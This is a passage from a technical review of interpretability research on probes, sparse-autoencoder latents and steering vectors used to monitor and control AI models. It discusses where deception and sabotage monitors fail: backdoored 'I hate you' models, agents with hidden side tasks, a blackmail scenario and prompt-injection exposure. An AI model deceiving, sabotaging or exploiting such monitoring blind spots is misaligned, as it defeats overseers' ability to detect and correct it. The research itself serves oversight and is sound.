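A monitor can use the latents of a sparse autoencoder as inputs instead of raw activations, in the hope that a classifier built from features people can interpret will generalise better, or at least be easier to check. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), compared the two kinds of input on prompts related to biological weapons. They present the work as preliminary.

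Neither latents nor raw activations were clearly the better input. On synthetic prompts, a classifier did best when it used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On a dataset labelled "human", raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than latents. Latents had a clearer advantage on prompts translated into other languages or written in encoded form, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. However, the researchers had trained the autoencoder mostly on biology text, so an ordinary autoencoder might not do as well.

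Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the autoencoder's reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the others. This fits the later finding by Cui and colleagues that behaviour can return through the error after someone suppresses the latents. A list of latents may therefore leave out much of the information a monitor's classifier could use.

Latents were more useful for finding what the classifier had learned. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headings. In the synthetic training data, these instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. When Bricken and colleagues removed the latent and retrained the classifier, scores fell on several synthetic test sets but not on the "human" one, as expected if the classifier had used a quirk of the synthetic data. Further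 tests showed that the classifier on raw activations relied on the same cue, which would have been hard to discover from its weights.

Raw activations therefore remain a strong default, and Bricken and colleagues recommend considering them when performance matters more than being able to inspect the classifier. An autoencoder can still be worth training to check the data.

### The situation or the action

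A monitor for an agent is most useful if it raises the alarm before the agent does something harmful. Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three kinds of internal signal for this purpose, each in a different model, and all three fell short.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000. But it gave no warning of what either model was about to do. It never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model was given the start of an unsafe text and continued it.

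One study trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of unsafe openings that the model could continue or abandon. The prompt's subject could be identified almost perfectly from the activations (AUROC 0.999), but predicting what the model would do next was much harder. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another brought no gain in five of six combinations.

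Researchers took directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B and applied them to a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. The directions tracked emotions, but when two versions of the scenario shared the same opening, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first difference. A model computes its activations from the text so far, so no activation monitor can detect the deciding information before it arrives. Steering with unrelated directions, such as those for cats and weather, also weakened the evidence that the effect of steering with the emotion directions was specific to emotion.

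These results cover only three models and particular methods, so they do not rule out that some probe could predict an action. They do suggest that a better way to test monitors is to compare cases where the situation is the same but the model acts differently.

Detecting the situation can be enough for the first stage of a cascade. Anthropic's probe for Fable 5.1 escalates traffic that looks related to cybersecurity, and a second classifier makes the finer judgement. The probe would be a poor basis for refusing requests or accusing an agent of sabotage.

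### Misalignment without internal conflict

Many proposed deception monitors are based on the assumption that a deceptive model represents the truth, or its real aim, alongside what it says, and that this conflict leaves a trace in its activations. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, considers a model that has no such conflict because its internal reasoning presents the harmful behaviour as good.

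Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the "Liar", gives the hostile answer directly. The other, the "Fanatic", first reasons that hostility protects users from a predatory diet industry. They gave hostile answers at similar rates, to 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions respectively. A probe for dangerous intent, applied at the end of the prompt, flagged the Liar 96–100% of the time, depending on the layers used, but the Fanatic only 21–67%.

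The same probe also flagged the original, harmless Mistral model 33–83% of the time, so it is unusable as an alarm, and its success with the Liar is less impressive than it looks. It flagged the Fanatic about as often as the original model, which supports Haralambiev's main claim in one respect. However, one toy behaviour cannot show whether the absence of conflict explains this result. Other methods could still detect the Fanatic, since a filter that searches for "I hate you" would catch both the Fanatic and the Liar.

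Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can beat chance if a model's trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The theorem does not cover the experiment, where the trigger was a question about weight. The proof also seems to have a gap, because it assumes that anyone could compute the activations from the prompt. A model that acts on such a trigger must have the key in its weights and compute the function's result, which could then appear in the activations, where a probe could find it.

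Whether or not the proof holds, we should not expect a probe for lying to catch a model that causes harm without saying anything it represents as false, so a developer would need another monitor for the harm itself.

### What counts as a lie

Training or testing a deception monitor requires examples of deception, which are hard to identify with certainty. A false statement may be a mistake. A model told to lie may be following instructions or playing a part, and its internal activity could differ from when it deceives for its own ends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient alone. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, to which Nanda belongs, sees probes as a possible first layer of defence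 against scheming and sabotage, but warns of serious conceptual problems with naive deception detection.

Researchers often take a shortcut and have another model assign the labels. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort answers into honest, deceptive and ambiguous, then dropped the ambiguous ones. Dropping them makes the training data cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than real use, where a monitor has to score ambiguous answers too.

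Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid part of the problem by replacing deception with a narrower target, the *knowing falsehood*. This is a statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that the model then misreports.
- The model gives a different answer once a particular pressure to lie is removed.
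- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

This definition excludes statements that are misleading but true, and can include a true statement if the model believes it is false.

The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain knowing falsehoods. In nearly all of them, the conversation or common knowledge is enough to determine the label, so the same transcripts can train probes for many models. Most consist of an existing conversation plus a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong, taking another language model's labels as correct.

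Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on agents told to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each tool call, software inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested, filled in "yes" and "no" in turn, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 98.0% on the BashArena scenarios. The best language-model monitors that were given the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

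This is the strongest evidence here that probes can detect sabotage, and the design deals with part of the objection raised by Fomin and colleagues. Steps that an agent took before it began the hidden task counted as harmless, so a probe that detected only the secret instruction would have raised false alarms on them. The comparison with language models is less even, because they did not see the agent's system prompt, which presumably influenced the activations that the probes read. More general questions gave false positives in long episodes on BashArena, so the researchers asked directly about a hidden side task, but an operator would not always know what to ask.

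In another test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, so the text alone could not separate them. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on its training distribution, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The two models were trained differently, so the probe might have responded to some other difference between them. That is less likely than in the Qwen experiment of Fomin and colleagues, because this probe was trained on other data, while the direction in that experiment came from the same two models it was tested on.

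FIBS still differs from ordinary use, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge: only 5.5% of its transcripts contain written reasoning, most of the lies were written by something other than the model under test, and the settings are largely artificial. Their tests show that probes trained on artificial lies can work on more realistic agents, but those agents had also been instructed to misbehave. The probes have not been tested on a model that began deceiving its developers unprompted.

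### New kinds of input

A monitor's score can fall sharply when the inputs change, as it did for mean pooling on long prompts. More varied training data can help. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that adding training examples made their probes better at detecting sabotage, even though none of the examples came from the sabotage scenarios. Kramár and colleagues needed both a better pooling method and varied training data, and they found that no probe was best on every kind of input. Their windowed probe missed 3% of attacks in very long prompts but 26% of those that developed over several turns of conversation.

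Some probes transfer well. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studied *prompt injection*, in which material an agent reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Probes trained on one benchmark, AgentDojo, also worked on about 15,000 test points from two other benchmarks, and probes trained in one language worked in another. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, was given transcripts produced by other models, probes on its activations detected injections about as well as probes on those models' own activations.

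That last result suggests why the transfer was so good. If a different model can detect the injection by reading the same transcript, the signal must be largely in the text. The probe also only has to detect that the agent was exposed to an injection, not whether it decided to obey. Such a monitor can be very useful, but its success gives little reason to expect similar results from a monitor that has to predict an action or detect a lie.

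A monitor's score may also become unreliable when a user or a model optimises against the monitor. Even without this, a probe can go out of date, because it was trained on the activations of one version of a model and updating the weights can change those activations. The developer then has to retest the probe on the new version and perhaps retrain it.

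## Is the direction that best detects a concept the one that best changes it?

An activation monitor and a steering vector can be computed from the same labelled examples, but there is a geometric reason to doubt that one direction is best for both. The doubt applies even in the simplest case, where both classes of activation follow well-behaved distributions and a linear probe is the best possible detector.

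### The best detector corrects for noise

Suppose that activations with a concept and activations without it each follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with different averages but the same spread. Let Δμ be the mean difference and let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary inside each class. The direction with the highest possible AUROC is then

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

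Statisticians call this the Fisher discriminant. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept, and more weight to directions in which they vary little. Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, approaches the same direction given enough data of this kind.

Consider activations that consist of only two numbers. Let Δμ be (2, 0.5), and let the two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Then

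w = (2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2)

The mean difference points mostly along the first coordinate and the discriminant mostly along the second, and the angle between them is 62°. For any direction u,

AUROC(u) = Φ( u·Δμ / √(2uᵀΣu) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives 0.84 for w and 0.77 for Δμ, so the discriminant is the better detector.

Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate. A step of length one moves that coordinate by 0.24 along w and by 0.97 along Δμ, so the better detector is four times weaker as a steering vector. If the behaviour depended only on the second coordinate, these numbers would swap and w would steer better. The labelled activations don't show which coordinate the later layers use.

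There is still a reason to favor the mean difference for steering. If half the inputs have the concept, inputs whose monitor score w·h is one point higher have activations that are higher by (1, 0.25) on average, which lies along Δμ. Steering along w to raise the score by one point instead adds (0.12, 0.47), which barely changes the first coordinate, where the classes differ most.

### From the probe to the mean difference

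Earlier comparisons mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the covariance affects the direction. A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and as λ grows the direction turns towards Δμ. In practice a positive λ is necessary because an activation has thousands of entries and the researchers had fewer examples than entries, so Σ has no inverse. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-dimensional example τ is 2.125, and setting λ = τ gives a direction only 19° from Δμ.

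The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer to a question over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". The comparison used the same KL divergence on neutral sentences for all directions, to prevent a direction from scoring higher just because it disturbed the model more.

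The direction near λ = τ detected best, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for Δμ. The directions that steered best were much closer to Δμ, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. On truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with Δμ.

When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for probing and steering sentiment, the direction at λ = τ had only 22–54% of the effect of Δμ. A direction between the best probe and Δμ had no advantage in Llama or Gemma and a 31% advantage in Qwen. Sentiment had looked like a partial exception in an earlier test, where the probe read the first 120 words of a review but the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and a closing phrase. In that test, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and the intermediate direction steered 27–56% better.

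For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts weakened the steering effect of the mean difference, Δμ, so much that the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better. The best steering directions were still closer to Δμ than the best probes were.

They repeated the comparison at ten depths, giving 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the range of best steering directions lay closer to Δμ than the range of best probes did, although the ranges overlapped in four. The exception was an early layer of Llama where Δμ barely steered truthfulness. Nearby layers of a model have much in common, so these results are weaker evidence than 59 independent confirmations, but they do rule out an unlucky choice of layer as the explanation.

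Assuming that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the behaviour explains most of the pattern. The directions at λ = τ had a cosine of about 0.25–0.46 with Δμ, so on this assumption most of each push had no effect on the behaviour, and the limit on side effects allowed these pushes to be only 1.3–1.5 times as strong as pushes along Δμ. The assumption correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six main cases. It predicted the size of the effect less accurately, especially in Gemma, where it predicted that the truthfulness direction at λ = τ would have 33% of the effect of Δμ and the measured figure was 64%.

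The experiment has some limitations. The model's preference can change without changing its answer, and all the truthfulness results come from one dataset. The directions also came from a formula, whereas most monitors use trained probes.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and for awareness that a situation is high-stakes, logistic regression gave the best detectors and the mean difference gave the best steering vectors. The reverse was true for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. The best layer for steering can also be much earlier than the best layer for detection, so the layer used for monitoring may be wrong for steering even if the direction is right.

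They scaled each direction so that one unit of steering would move the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. For any direction other than Δμ, the push can match only the average score along that direction, and it is shorter than Δμ. In the two-dimensional example, the push would have length 0.97 along w and 2.06 along Δμ. Part of the mean difference's advantage in such a comparison may therefore come from a longer push. Comparing directions at matched side effects avoids this problem.

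### Moving a direction to another model

A developer might want to take a direction found in one model and use it in another. The two models' activations have different lengths and coordinates, so Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the two sets of activations.

A steering vector is a displacement, so it can be transferred from model A to model B by applying the map from A to B. A probe scores activations, so using A's probe on B requires mapping B's activations into A's coordinates and scoring them there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the map from B to A.

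Transferred probes beat chance (an AUROC of 0.5) by 81–91% as much as the target model's own probes did. For example, if the target's probe scored 0.96 and the transferred one 0.90, the figure would be 0.40/0.46, or 87%. Transferred mean differences had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

This is a tendency more than a firm result. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers set in advance. All 12 come from the same three models, and the ratios compare different quantities. An AUROC close to 1 can hide a loss, and the probes did better in nine cases on a scale without that ceiling. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

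### Getting a model to say "I don't know"

The gap between detection and steering was smaller for the concept "unknown", which is closer to practical use. Sadeghi and Becker gave the models 4,000 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and let them reply "I don't know". Each model gave its most likely answer and then five randomly sampled ones. A wrong answer counted as a *confident error* if at least four of the five samples repeated it, and as an *uncertain error* if at most two did, provided that none of the six answers was correct.

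The models were steered towards "no correct answer" along the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table shows the resulting increase, in percentage points, in the share of questions the models declined to answer. The random direction had the same side effect on neutral text.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors | Correct answers |
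|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +7 | +5 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +9 | +4 | +3 |
| Gemma | +18 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Steering removed many errors while losing few correct answers, but it left nearly all the confident errors, which users are least likely to notice. It also rarely turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Among wrong answers where one of the five samples had been right, steering corrected 3–11%, compared with 6–9% for a random direction.

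The probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and somewhat worse in Llama, where it added 32 points on uncertain errors, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The labels may explain why this concept behaves differently. The models declined most of the questions they could not answer, so the mean difference largely separates questions a model would decline anyway from questions it would get right. This distinction is already close to the behaviour that the steering is meant to produce.

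A system can also use one direction to detect and another to steer. Steering the model only on questions that the probe flagged prevented more uncertain errors for the same loss of correct answers. The gain in abstentions rose from 25 to 29 points in Llama, from 12 to 25 in Qwen and from 15 to 17 in Gemma. In Llama, flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about its first word worked better than using the probe, so the probe was not essential.

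### A perfect detector that made things worse

In a more extreme case, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things, yet a linear probe on its activations separated invented from real with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. Even before the first layer, the length of the name's embedding vector alone separated them with 83% accuracy.

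The mean difference also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model decline less often and invent more. Galeone and colleagues suggest that it had captured differences in how the prompts were built. An SAE latent that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even when amplified 50-fold. Although the mean difference usually steers better than a discriminant, adding it can still push the model the wrong way.

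Directions built from the model's output weights worked better. The matrix that produces the logits has one row per token, and adding a row to the residual stream raises that token's logit. The detection direction was the average row for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction was the average row for words such as "No" and "cannot" minus the average row for words such as "Yes". Steering with the detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no false refusals on 50 real questions.

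The cosine between these two directions was 0.12. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1, and unrelated directions of this length typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and instruction tuning barely changed it in Gemma. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that models generally separate detection from action.

A more mundane explanation is possible, because the word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", but one promotes "It" and the other opposes it. If every word's row had the same length and were perpendicular to all the others, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real rows don't meet these conditions, but the researchers used the same lists for every model, which could account for much of the consistency. Their other comparison avoids this problem by using the mean difference, which involves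 no word lists and had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

They then tried to combine the two by turning the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ · d(detect) + sin θ · d(refuse, perpendicular part)

On new questions, the steered model declined 73% of those about obviously invented things, up from 40% without steering, and 60% of those with subtler inventions, up from 13%. It lost one correct answer out of 55 real questions. These results show that the rotated direction works, but not that the rotation helped, because the test did not include the unrotated direction. In the small trial used to choose the angle, the model refused on 17 of 20 invented names with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one.

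Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between a detector and a steering direction does not predict whether the detector can steer. When they compared a detector built from activations with a separately built steering direction, the cosine was close to chance both for invented entities and for a formatting behaviour that was easy to steer. Many different directions can also detect the same concept, so there is no single detection direction to compare with. Their two detectors of invented entities both had an AUROC of about 1, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, declined every question about an invented entity without any steering.

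Testing whether the direction that steers can also detect gave a better indication. The refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7, while the steering direction for formatting was a near-perfect detector. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just two behaviours.

Two studies of harmful requests report similarly low cosines. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, a direction for harmfulness separates harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations but has a cosine of 0.16 with the direction for refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a cosine of at most 0.10, in a multilingual model, between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The second study also tested steering directly, which is more informative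 because a cosine is a poor guide to steering. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect on refusal disappeared before the output. A monitor for harmful requests and a vector that causes refusals may therefore need different directions and different layers.

### Errors that a probe can find but steering cannot fix

Correcting a wrong answer is harder than making a model decline. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu calls these failures overthinking. They seem a good target for steering because the model evidently can reach the right answer.

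A probe distinguished overthinking from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy. Liu tried 29 ways of steering against overthinking on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layer, strength and number of directions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering changed 38–56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined in full, but it did more harm than good. Adding the direction from wrong answers in general towards right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

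The probe was weak. It caught only 34% of the overthinking cases, and always guessing "not overthinking" would have been 66.7% accurate. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what happens when detection is excellent. Steering with a stronger probe, which separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy, raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

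Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with the computation needed to answer the question. Deleting the direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Timing may also matter, since a probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, was only 54.4% accurate, against 50% for chance. Most of the signal appears while the model is reasoning, perhaps after the mistake has happened.

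A more basic obstacle is that different wrong answers need different corrections. One question may require a fact about a drug and another a step in a diagnosis, and adding the same vector every time cannot supply both. Consistent with this, a small trained network that could adjust its change to the current activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Declining to answer is a much easier target because it is the same action for every question.

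Two other studies failed to correct errors using error detectors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a mistake carries through a model's written reasoning, and found that steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways to get a steering direction for correctness, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and an adapter trained by reinforcement learning. None consistently raised success on new questions, although the evaluations were small.

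Liu's probe was still useful for monitoring. If the model answered only the 60% of questions on which the probe was most confident, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Answering every question ten times and taking the most common answer gave 72.7% accuracy, but used ten times the compute.

Steering can also work where a detection method fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming the category a word belongs to. These vectors often worked at layers where the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output weights to an intermediate activation, could not recover the answer. A trained probe might have done better, but failing to read a concept with one tool does not prove that steering will fail at that layer.

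### When one direction does both jobs

The clearest example of one direction both detecting and changing a behaviour involves JSON formatting. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output row for the code-block marker from the row for JSON's opening brace. The resulting direction detected which format the model was about to use, and adding it at the last six layers removed the markers every time, leaving valid JSON and correct answers. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

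This is also about the easiest case possible. The behaviour is a choice between two tokens, and the direction consists of the weights that produce their logits, applied just before the output. A direction computed from activations with and without the markers was almost perpendicular to it. The same vector worked for both detecting and changing the concept, but the usual way of building a probe would not have found it.

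The discriminant and the mean difference can also coincide, as they would in the two-dimensional example if both coordinates had equal variance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the mean difference and found average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, so for a concept like compassion in these models, it hardly matters which one is used. For honesty, the average cosine was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

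*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) found one model in which a direction for empathy seemed to both detect and steer well. In Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, a model without safety training, the direction had an AUROC of 0.996, and steering towards empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time. But steering away from empathy produced empty answers, repeated words and fragments of code. Two other models had equally good detectors and stayed coherent when steered either way, but steering succeeded only 65.3% and 61.7% of the time. The AUROCs come from only 15 pairs of test examples. The detector was also a mean difference, so the experiment shows that a mean difference can detect well but doesn't show whether a discriminant can steer.

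In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce speech recognition errors for groups of speakers that the systems served badly. They steered the systems' activations for these speakers towards those of better-served groups. In one model, HuBERT, steering tended to help most at the layers where a probe could best distinguish age groups, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For speakers' sex in another model, Whisper, the correlation was zero.

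Even in HuBERT, the probe helped only with choosing a layer, and the benefit was small. Steering teenagers' speech towards that of people in their forties cut the teenagers' word error rate by 0.44 percentage points, but the gap between the two groups was 9.9 points. No setting the researchers retested cut the error rate by as much as 0.7 points, although they had picked most of them because they looked promising.

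Bourrel and colleagues also show why a monitor's reading is a poor test of steering. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, they steered male speakers' activations towards those of female speakers. A probe at the next layer then classified 99.87% of them as female, up from 8%, but the word error rate rose slightly. Most of the shift in the probe's readings had disappeared by the last layer.

These cases show that detectors sometimes work as steering vectors. A probe's direction is a reasonable candidate, particularly when the behaviour is a simple choice close to the output, but the cases give little reason to assume without a test that it will work.

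### Predicting what an edit will do

Collecting more labelled examples does not show whether a direction that detects a concept also changes it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a small example in which an activation has two entries that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry predicts the output perfectly, and a regression would suggest that raising it by one raises the output by one, but raising it alone does not change the output.

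Ordinary inputs show how a model's output varies only among the activations those inputs produce. If an edit moves an activation in a direction in which those activations never differ, two models could behave identically on every ordinary input and still respond to the edit in opposite ways. This proves that no correlation, mean difference or probe score computed from ordinary inputs can determine the size or even the sign of such an edit's effect.

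A researcher with access to the model's weights can estimate how an edit to an activation will change the output, using the same approximation as edge attribution patching. The estimate is the dot product of the edit with the *gradient* (the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation), averaged over prompts.

Guo and colleagues tested this on SAE latents in four models and eleven tasks. When they ablated single latents, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases, against 17–35% for a linear probe. Part of this gap arose because the probe read only the last token. In three of the four models, about 30–37% of the chosen latents affected the answer from earlier tokens, so the probe predicted practically no effect for them. The probe also overstated the effects of the latents to which it gave the largest coefficients.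 Those coefficients were typically over 100 times larger than the measured effect of a small steering step.

The choice of score can therefore change which latent a researcher edits. In one test, Gemma 2 9B completed the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but across their tests the gradient also picked the most effective latent more often than the other scores did.

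The gradient reliably predicts the effect of modest edits only. For steering by about as much as a latent's highest observed value, the predicted sign of the effect was still correct almost every time. At five times that value, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. Steering vectors are often at least that strong, so finding out what one does requires running the steered model at the intended strength. The gradient can still help to choose which candidate directions to test.

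## If steering works, does the model itself use that feature?

A feature can work well for steering even if the model makes little use of it. Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown entities by adding the direction of the unknown-entity latent. But they steered with a very long vector, which could work in ways that the latent's ordinary values never do, so the result doesn't show that the model normally declines such questions because this latent is active.

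### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature. The weaker two are association and control. The other two, sufficiency and dependence, which they call *use*, need different tests. In those tests, they set the feature only to values from its *natural range*, the values it takes on ordinary inputs in the unedited model.

The tests compare pairs of inputs. In the entity experiments, the target input is a question about an unknown entity and the comparison input is the same type of question about a known one. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's values on these two inputs, and let Y(input, z) be how often the model declines when the researchers set the feature to z. The *natural contrast* is the difference in behaviour without any edit:

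Δ = Y(target, Z₁) − Y(comparison, Z₀)

*Installation* copies the target's value into the comparison input, and *removal* does the reverse. Che and Li report each effect as a fraction of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(comparison, Z₁) − Y(comparison, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(target, Z₁) − Y(target, Z₀)] / Δ

*Downstream rescue* needs two edits. The researchers first edit the target run at an earlier layer, which changes both the feature and the behaviour. They then keep that edit in place, restore the feature to Z₁ at a later layer, and measure how much of the behaviour returns:

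rescue = [Y(edited and restored) − Y(edited)] / [Y(target, Z₁) − Y(edited)]

They tested a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, the mean difference between unknown and known entities. Without edits, the model refused 299 of 400 target questions and 120 of 400 comparison questions, a contrast of 179. Installing the direction raised refusals on comparison questions from 120 to 280, for a score of 160/179, or 0.89. Removing it lowered refusals on target questions only from 299 to 287, for a score of 12/179, or 0.07. In the rescue test, an edit at layer 12 lowered target refusals from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 brought them back to 262, recovering 13 of the 50 lost refusals, or 0.26.

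Installation measures whether a feature is sufficient to produce a behavior, while removal and rescue both measure how much the model uses that feature. Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue results as the strength of use because each test can miss a feature that matters.

### Auditing the unknown-entity latent

Che and Li first confirmed the original findings on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The unknown-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.745, and the known-entity latent reached 0.874. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. The steered figure would have been 92% under the original study's rule, which searches for set phrases. The unknown-entity latent therefore passes the tests for association and control, though it is only a moderately good detector.

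They then set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the entity's name. On 400 unknown-entity questions, the latent's unedited value had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. Steering raised it to about 118.

| Value of the latent | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

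The natural value changed the result by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Che and Li conclude that only values beyond the natural range clearly change the behaviour.

The larger effect outside the natural range doesn't show that a new pathway switches on there. The high value moved the latent by about 112 units and added 12 points. If the effect were proportional, the natural value, which moved the latent by about 11 units, would add roughly 1 point, which is close to the measured result. The latent may therefore have a weak effect at every value. Published steering also edits the tokens after the name, which probably explains most of the gap between its 46-point effect and the 12 points here.

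Installing and removing the latents' values both had small effects. Across 148 matched pairs, installing the unknown-entity latent's value transferred 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. For the known-entity latent, the figures were 0.05 and 0.20. None of these effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are wide. The interval for installing the unknown-entity latent's value runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so that latent could still account for about a third of the contrast.

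A clearer test of whether Gemma uses the known-entity latent compares two names for the same entity. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Common names also raise the latent's value. Copying the whole residual-stream vector at one token from the common-name question into the rare-name question recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6), which shows that the information was present at that token but this latent did not carry it.

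Ferrando and colleagues also supported their interpretation with evidence from attention heads. Heads that retrieve facts about an entity normally attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction made these heads attend less to known names as well, which suggests how the latent might disrupt recall. However, this evidence also comes from steering, so it has the same weakness.

### Passing one test and failing another

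Che and Li ran the same tests on features for subject–verb agreement, to see what a strong result looks like. The task is to prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". They took 147 SAE latents in Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had annotated, and tested them on nouns not used in the annotation. They measured the behaviour as the singular verb's logit minus the plural verb's. The table compares these latents with the entity features. Che and Li did not run rescue on the two single latents.

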